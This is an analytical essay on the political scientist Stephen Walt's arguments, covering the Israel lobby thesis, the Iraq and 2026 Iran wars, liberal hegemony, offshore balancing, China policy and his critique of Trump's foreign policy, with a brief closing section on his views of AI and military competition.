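In April 2002, Bush demanded that Ariel Sharon withdraw Israeli forces from Palestinian cities, but he was soon calling Sharon "a man of peace". Mearsheimer and Walt attribute the change mainly to pressure from Israel's supporters in Congress, the administration and the evangelical movement. Fishman traced the same process, interviewing American officials, and gave more weight to events in the region. In January 2002, for example, Israel had captured a ship carrying nearly 50 tons of weapons that Palestinian officials had bought from Iran, which damaged American trust in Yasser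 Arafat. Officials have reason to deny that lobbyists swayed them, but Mearsheimer and Walt would have had a stronger case if they had questioned those involved.

### What they said about Iraq

The 2006 article called pressure from Israel and the lobby a "critical" factor, though not the only one, behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The book called the lobby, and especially its neoconservatives, the principal driving force. It argued that the lobby was not enough on its own to cause the war, and that the attacks of 11 September also had a profound effect, but that without the lobby there would almost certainly have been no war. The authors did not blame American Jews, 52 per cent of whom supported the war, compared with 62 per cent of the general public.

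Mearsheimer and Walt pointed out that in 1998 neoconservatives had publicly urged Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein. Four days after 11 September, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, pressed for an attack on Iraq. Philip Zelikow, who served on a presidential intelligence board, said in 2002 that the "unstated threat" from Iraq was to Israel.

This is good evidence that influential people wanted the war and that Israel's security mattered to some of them, but it does not show that Bush and Dick Cheney would have decided otherwise without them. Mearsheimer and Walt acknowledge that the neoconservatives had failed to bring about a war before the September 11 attacks. The claim also depends on counting the neoconservatives as part of the lobby, although they had wider ambitions for American power.

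### Charges of antisemitism and carelessness

The ADL called the working paper "amateurish and biased" in *A Review of Mearsheimer and Walt's "The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy"* (2006). Dershowitz (2006) said the paper depicted a cabal, and claimed on television that Mearsheimer and Walt had taken material from neo-Nazi websites. Other critics accused them of questioning the loyalty of American Jews, and some noted that David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, had praised the paper.

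Mearsheimer and Walt replied that they had used scholarly works and mainstream newspapers, and that Duke's praise was no evidence of what they believed. They rejected the idea of dual loyalty as an antisemitic slander, and said that Americans were entitled to lobby for a country they cared about. In the article, they had denied that the lobby was a conspiracy and compared it to the farm lobby. But they had also called AIPAC "a de facto agent for a foreign government" with "a stranglehold on Congress", which was careless wording on a subject with such a history. They later accepted that they could have chosen some words better.

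The Israeli historian Benny Morris accused Walt and John Mearsheimer of numerous historical errors. They admitted a few minor ones, but said that seven scholars had read the manuscript and that the *London Review* had checked it carefully. MERIP's *The Israel Lobby in Perspective* (2007), which criticized their thesis on other grounds, found that almost every such charge rested on a misreading of their paper.

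### A domestic explanation from two realists

This is an unusual book for two realists to have written. Structural realists expect pressure from other states to shape policy more than domestic groups do, and lobbies have little role in Mearsheimer's offensive realism. In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt had listed several defeats for pro-Israel groups and written that these groups "fall well short of controlling" American policy in the Middle East. Walt had also warned, as Fishman points out, that people's views of a lobby's importance depend on what they think the policy should be.

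Realism and the lobby thesis are compatible, because Kenneth Waltz did not offer a theory of foreign policy and a very strong state can survive ignoring its interests for a long time. Mearsheimer and Walt use realism to work out what the United States ought to do, and the lobby to explain why it does something else. But this exposes them to Walt's own warning. Someone who thinks Israel is a valuable ally will see much less to explain.

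### The 2026 war with Iran

Walt has continued to defend the thesis during the wars that followed the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, he argued in *The War for Trump's Ego* (2025) that the attacks were about less than they seemed. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and on 17 March Walt published *The Israel Lobby's Responsibility for the Iran War* (2026) in *Foreign Policy*.

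In the column, which Al Majalla reprinted as *The Israel lobby's responsibility for the Iran war*, Walt held Trump ultimately responsible for the war and Netanyahu directly responsible too. He warned that evidence about the decision was still limited, but noted that Trump had surrounded himself with strong supporters of Israel and had acknowledged a debt to pro-Israel donors. AIPAC and other groups had also worked against the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018. Walt argued that the lobby had made it almost impossible for presidents to restrain Israel, leaving Netanyahu free to attack Gaza and several other countries. He again said it would be wrong to blame American Jews, and noted that the liberal pro-Israel group J Street had condemned the war.

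This claim was more cautious than the one about Iraq. Walt did not say that the war would have been impossible without the lobby, and he agreed with the analyst Steven Simon that Israel had not compelled the United States to fight. The views of Trump's advisers suggest that Trump heard little criticism of Israel, but they do not show who persuaded him to go to war. Mearsheimer went further in *With Steve Walt on the Lobby & Iran* (2026), saying that Israel and the lobby had played a central role in pushing the United States into the war. In later columns, Walt said that the war was obviously a mistake and called for holding its advocates to account.

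Jacobin's *Reasons of Empire* (2026) objected that commentators blame Israel whenever the United States enters a Middle Eastern quagmire, and named the Mearsheimer and Walt controversy as the best-known example. Levy was more sympathetic in *Is the Israel Lobby Doomed?* (2026), where he called Mearsheimer and Walt prescient and said that pro-Israel influence on American politics was weaker than ever.

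American opinion has also changed sharply over Gaza. In *How the Israel Lobby Is Losing Its Grip*, an interview with Ian Lustick and Eli Clifton about their book on the lobby, Current Affairs asked why government policy had nevertheless changed so little. This gap between opinion and policy is a problem for the view that public sympathy explains American support for Israel. It is much less of a problem for Chomsky's view, because a government pursuing its own strategic interests could also ignore a change in public opinion.

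## Offshore balancing, the foreign-policy elite and the Foreign Policy column

*The Israel Lobby and U.S. Foreign Policy* explained American policy in the Middle East by the influence of the Israel lobby. In *The Hell of Good Intentions* (2018), Walt gave a similar explanation for American foreign policy as a whole since the Cold War. He argued that this policy had failed badly, and that presidents of both parties kept to it because the people who make and debate foreign policy in Washington had a stake in it.

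### Liberal hegemony and its record

Walt calls the failed strategy liberal hegemony. The United States tried to turn the order it had built with its Cold War allies into a global one by spreading democracy and open markets and drawing other countries into institutions it led. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New U.S. Grand Strategy*, an interview from Trump's second term, Walt recalled that the strategy's optimistic supporters expected membership of these institutions to turn China into a democracy over time and were willing to use force against holdouts such as Iraq and Libya.

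Walt thinks the strategy was bound to provoke resistance. A plan to make every country a liberal democracy threatens every government that is not one, so China and Russia pushed back. In his view, American troops occupied countries where nobody in Washington knew how to build a democracy, and the rush to globalize hurt the American economy and helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Craig (2019), in *Review of Stephen Walt, The Hell of Good Intentions*, notes that Walt also argues that NATO's expansion fed Russian fears of the West, and that American efforts to promote democracy in the Middle East mostly produced failed states and extremism.

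Craig, a historian of American foreign policy, agrees that the record is terrible but thinks the case rests overwhelmingly on the invasion of Iraq. Without that war, he says, nobody would call the period a disaster, and nothing Clinton or Obama did was remotely comparable. He also wishes Walt had answered Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry, who blame the war on realism. They see Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld as nationalists, not liberals, who used force against a state they thought dangerous. Walt and many other prominent realists publicly opposed the invasion before it began, so the charge is hard to sustain against them. But if Deudney and Ikenberry are right about Cheney and Rumsfeld, liberal hegemony was only partly to blame for the worst failure on Walt's list.

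### How the strategy survives

Walt's explanation of why the United States kept to a failing strategy begins with the country's safety. With weak neighbours and two oceans around it, the United States can survive serious mistakes, which leaves domestic groups more room to shape its foreign policy. After the Soviet collapse, they had more room than ever.

The collapse also removed the main reason for such a large foreign-policy establishment. Ben Rhodes, an adviser to Obama, called this community of officials, think-tank analysts and commentators "the Blob". Walt argues that its members took to liberal hegemony because it gave them jobs, influence and important things to do. Newcomers soon learned that straying far from the consensus was bad for their careers. McKinney (2023), writing in *Modern Age*, called Walt's account a "sociology of the Blob" and contrasted it with Mearsheimer's view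 that liberalism always contained the causes of its own destruction.

According to Walt, the establishment wins support by inflating threats, exaggerating benefits and hiding costs. The Iraq war offers examples of all three. Officials warned that waiting for firm proof of Iraq's weapons might mean waiting for a mushroom cloud, and they predicted that a democratic Iraq would inspire its neighbours. The government then borrowed to pay for the war and fought it with volunteers, so most Americans neither served nor paid higher taxes.

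Foreign-policy figures also faced little penalty for failure. According to Craig, Walt lists the mistakes and failed predictions of prominent figures, then names the think tanks they now run or the university chairs they hold. Elliott Abrams's career fits the pattern. He pleaded guilty in 1991 to withholding information from Congress about the Iran-Contra affair, returned to the White House under George W. Bush to work on the Middle East, and became Trump's envoy for Venezuela in 2019.

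Much of this evidence would look the same if officials simply found the strategy convincing. Any profession tends to promote people whose judgement its senior members trust, and they usually trust those who agree with them. Walt grants the establishment good intentions in his title. His best answer to this objection is that people who kept getting policy wrong were still promoted, when colleagues who cared mainly about getting it right would have stopped listening to them. That answer is convincing on Iraq, where the error is plain, but less so on NATO expansion, which its supporters can still defend as the reason Russia has not attacked Poland or the Baltic states.

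### A rule for using American power

Walt's alternative is offshore balancing, which he and Mearsheimer set out in *The Case for Offshore Balancing* (2016). They published it during a presidential campaign in which both Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump were questioning America's role abroad. In a Pew poll that April, 57 per cent of Americans had wanted their country to deal with its own problems and let others manage theirs as best they could.

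The strategy starts from the unusual safety of the United States. Because no neighbour threatens it, it can send forces anywhere in the world. A state that dominated Europe or Northeast Asia would have the same freedom, possibly with a larger economy, and might use it in the Western Hemisphere. Those two regions matter because they contain the other great powers and much of the world's industry. The Persian Gulf matters because of its oil. In each region, the United States should follow the same rule:

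1. If no state is close to dominating the region, keep American forces out and watch the balance of power.
2. If a potential hegemon appears, rely on local powers to contain it and help them where necessary.
3. If they cannot contain it, send American forces, before a war if need be, and bring them home once the danger has passed.

Walt sees no potential hegemon in Europe. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that Europe has three to four times Russia's population and ten times its GDP, and that until very recently it spent two to four times as much on its armed forces each year. In his view, Russia can hurt its neighbours but cannot march to the English Channel. He therefore wants the United States to hand Europeans the main responsibility for their own defence, gradually and on friendly terms, and to become a largely political member of NATO over a decade or so.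 The interviewer, James Lindsay, worried that frightened European governments would make separate deals with Moscow. Walt thought few would, and said that doubts about American protection were already making Europe rearm.

Walt does not think any state, including Iran, is about to dominate the Gulf either. He wants normal relations with every country there, so that Washington could shift its support as the balance of power changed. His model is American policy between 1945 and 1991, when the United States had partners in the region but no large permanent force and, he says, did not try to run local politics. This account is too generous, since the CIA helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister in 1953, and the United States favoured Iraq in the 1980s, which helped a government that later invaded Kuwait.

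Walt makes an exception for Asia, because China might be able to dominate the region and its neighbours could not easily stop it on their own. He would keep American forces there at least as large as they are, and probably enlarge them. He would also keep the policy of strategic ambiguity on Taiwan, under which Washington accepts voluntary unification with China, opposes coercion and does not say exactly how it would respond to an attack. He adds that other realists disagree and that no theory settles the matter.

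Offshore balancing is far from isolationism, since Walt also wants more diplomacy and continued trade. He expects it to save a lot of money on defence, but he would not name a figure without doing the calculations and ruled out halving the budget.

### The case for staying

In their 2016 exchange with Mearsheimer and Walt, *Should America Retrench?*, Hal Brands and Peter Feaver warned of the risks of dismantling alliances and bringing troops home. American forces abroad may prevent the rivalries that offshore balancers would monitor from a distance. Walt says the strategy worked "remarkably well" for most of the period after 1900. It did for the United States, which entered both world wars late and emerged stronger, but the wars still took place in Europe and Asia. An American president might well prefer paying for a garrison to waiting to see whether local powers can cope.

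Timing is also a problem. The National Interest's *Why Offshore Balancing Won't Work* called the idea "less a strategy than an attitude toward strategy", because leaders could not act on it. The third step depends especially on knowing early enough that local powers will fail, and on having bases and willing partners to return to. Walt's answer is to leave slowly and stay involved where a potential hegemon already exists. This addresses the problem in Asia, but it means the strategy is new mainly in Europe and the Gulf.

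Allies that lose American protection might also build nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer and Walt accept that a few might, but say that liberal hegemony did no better at preventing this, since India and Pakistan expanded their arsenals and North Korea built its first bomb while the United States was at its strongest. Governments usually want the bomb because they fear attack, and American efforts to overthrow regimes add to that fear. This argument is persuasive about North Korea and Iran, but much less so about Japan and South Korea, which have refrained from building nuclear weapons in large part because the United States guarantees their security.

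Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, the critics of soft balancing, joined Ikenberry in *Don't Come Home, America* (2013) to argue that the alliances are worth their cost. They say the alliances calm regional rivalries and give Washington influence over economic questions. In 1967, for instance, West Germany's central bank promised not to exchange its dollars for gold while American politicians were talking of withdrawing troops. Walt replies that protection encourages allies to neglect their own defence. He also points to the $4–6 trillion spent on the long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and to the years defence planners spent on insurgents when they could have been thinking about China. But most of that money and time went to fighting wars rather than defending Germany or Japan, and a president could give up regime change while keeping every alliance.

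Feaver claimed the strategy had already failed, because Obama had moved decisively towards it in 2012 and the Islamic State had risen as a result. In *Don't Knock Offshore Balancing Until You've Tried It* (2016), Walt denied that Obama had tried it. He had a point, since the United States kept its alliances and its bases in the Gulf throughout. Still, Obama had withdrawn American troops from Iraq at the end of 2011, as an offshore balancer would have done, and sent some back in 2014.

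Craig objects from the opposite direction. He thinks offshore balancing would have been much better than liberal hegemony after 1991, but finds it a tame conclusion to such an angry book, because it keeps American forces in reserve for a great-power contest with China. He also sees an inconsistency, because if a domestic elite could push the world's strongest state into decades of self-defeating policy, the international system does not determine what great powers do, and a contest with China need not be inevitable.

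### Where Walt and Mearsheimer differ on China

Unlike his co-author Mearsheimer, Walt doesn't think conflict with China is inevitable. Mearsheimer insists that China "cannot rise peacefully", as quoted in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Addressing the China Challenge*. He expects China to seek control of Asia as it grows stronger, and wants the United States to do everything short of starting a world war to slow it down. Walt used to share some of this fear. In a 2023 column, the Quincy Institute's *Stop Worrying About Chinese Hegemony in Asia*, he included himself among the realists who had made similar arguments, but said China probably couldn't gain control of Asia.

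He developed that argument in the 2025 article *Hedging on Hegemony*, which examines the ruinous failures of France, Germany and Japan to achieve hegemony. He expects a Chinese attempt to fail for the same reasons. On the International Security podcast, he conceded that forming a coalition in Asia is difficult because wide seas separate China's neighbours and some, notably Japan and South Korea, have a bitter history. But he said the neighbours were spending more on arms, the Biden administration had brought Tokyo and Seoul closer together, and Vietnam had improved its relations with Washington. Walt said he would advise Xi Jinping to proceed slowly, putting pressure on one neighbour at a time. He doubted this would work, since everyone can now watch China's forces and its neighbours could, as a last resort, acquire nuclear weapons.

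This disagreement matters for policy because Walt thinks the United States could help provoke the Chinese bid for hegemony that it fears. He argues that states seek hegemony partly because they believe others are out to destroy them and that their chances will only get worse. He therefore thinks American officials should stop suggesting that they want to end Communist Party rule. With the economist Dani Rodrik, he proposed sorting relations with China into actions neither side will take against the other, issues they will bargain over, such as trade, and steps each may take alone to protect itself without trying to weaken the other. Walt thinks the loss of Taiwan would be a serious setback but would not end American influence in Asia, because it would also alarm other countries into seeking closer ties with Washington.

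The argument depends on the United States holding the coalition together. In June 2025, Walt said on the podcast that trade wars with Asian partners could undermine it and "make this article look silly in 30 years". By May 2026 he was writing that Chinese hegemony might be happening, citing tariffs, cuts in science funding, a smaller diplomatic presence and the transfer of forces to the Middle East. These are changes in American behaviour, so they don't show that Mearsheimer was right about China's intentions.

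### The *Foreign Policy* column

Walt made much of this case as a columnist. He began blogging for *Foreign Policy*'s website in 2009, and the blog became a regular column. He uses it to argue about policy and to apply academic theories to the news, as in *What IR Theory Predicts About Trump 2.0* (2025).

*Democratic Peace Theory, R.I.P.* (2025) examines the rise and possible fall of the idea that democracies do not fight one another. Walt had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that the evidence for this idea was mixed at best, and that making states democratic does not reliably make them peaceful. He also noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had both built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and intervened all over the developing world, though that comparison is not evidence of how democracies treat each other.

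Other columns are closer to polemic. *The Top 10 Trump Administration Foreign-Policy Mistakes* (2025) appeared less than eight months into Trump's second term and called it a "voluntary liquidation of a great power's status". *The United States Has Become a Rogue State* (2026) advised other countries on how to respond. Walt then returned to the top-10 format in August 2026 with *The Top 10 Ways Trump Has Made America Weaker*.

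### Why he denies that Trump is a realist

Walt has said that Trump was right that Europe had neglected its defences and globalization had gone too far, and that putting America first could pass for a crude kind of realism. But he thinks Trump's policies contradict each other. Trump wants allies to spend more on defence but damages their economies with tariffs. He regards China as the main rival but quarrels with India and most American allies in Asia. He cuts research and attacks universities, although military power now depends on science. A realist wants many friends and few enemies, and Walt cannot see what the United States gains from picking fights with Canada or Denmark.

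In *The Predatory Hegemon*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Walt (2026) called Trump's strategy predatory hegemony. All great powers try to get the better of their rivals, but a predatory hegemon does the same to its allies. It would rather make a small gain while its partner loses than a larger one that benefits the partner even more. Walt's precedents include Athens's rule over its empire and the Soviet Union's relations with its Warsaw Pact allies. In July 2025, Trump put a 40 per cent tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The same month, European Union leaders accepted a one-sided trade deal in the hope that he would go on supporting Ukraine.

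Walt expects such methods to work for a while and then fail, because other countries have alternatives. The American share of world goods exports fell from 16 per cent in 1950 to 8 per cent, while China's rose from under 1 per cent to about 15. Weeks after Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50 per cent, Narendra Modi was at a summit in China with Xi and Vladimir Putin. Threats to abandon allies also lose their force, because allies stop believing Trump if he never carries them out, and he has nothing left to threaten them with if he does. Deals made under pressure are hard to enforce, and China never bought all the American goods it had promised to buy in 2020. Walt predicts that the United States will become poorer, less secure and less influential. He does not expect a grand coalition against it, because he considers it too strong and too well placed.

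In the essay, Walt attributes the policy to Trump's character, his transactional view of every relationship and his belief that America's leverage will last. He says experienced advisers such as James Mattis and H. R. McMaster restrained Trump in his first term. This is awkward for Walt, because in *The Hell of Good Intentions* he had blamed America's failures on the establishment such men came from. Walt told Chris Hedges that he had not expected Trump to attempt so much in foreign policy, or to do it so fast.

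### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is a small part of Walt's work. When the Fletcher Security Review asked him in February 2024 about the future of his field, he named AI as a development that scholars would have to theorize because it would affect the balance of power and much else. He compared it with the invention of nuclear weapons, which led to theories of deterrence and arms control only after some time. Kenneth Waltz thought that even nuclear weapons left the basic situation of states unchanged, since each still had to protect itself, and Walt remains torn over how much they reduced rivalry. Gunitsky (2026) wrote in *We're all going to die?* that almost nobody in international relations was asking how a threat to the whole species would affect global politics.

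Walt was firmer when Lindsay asked him whether AI would challenge realism. He said it would not make the theory obsolete, because realist ideas are a couple of millennia old and apply wherever no central authority keeps the peace. But he thinks new technology is changing military competition, and he admitted he had no compelling answers to some of the problems it raises. His example was the choice between drones, which AI and better surveillance are making more dangerous, and the expensive aircraft carriers that the United States already knows how to operate. China has fewer old systems to maintain, which is one reason he considers it a more formidable competitor than the Soviet Union was.
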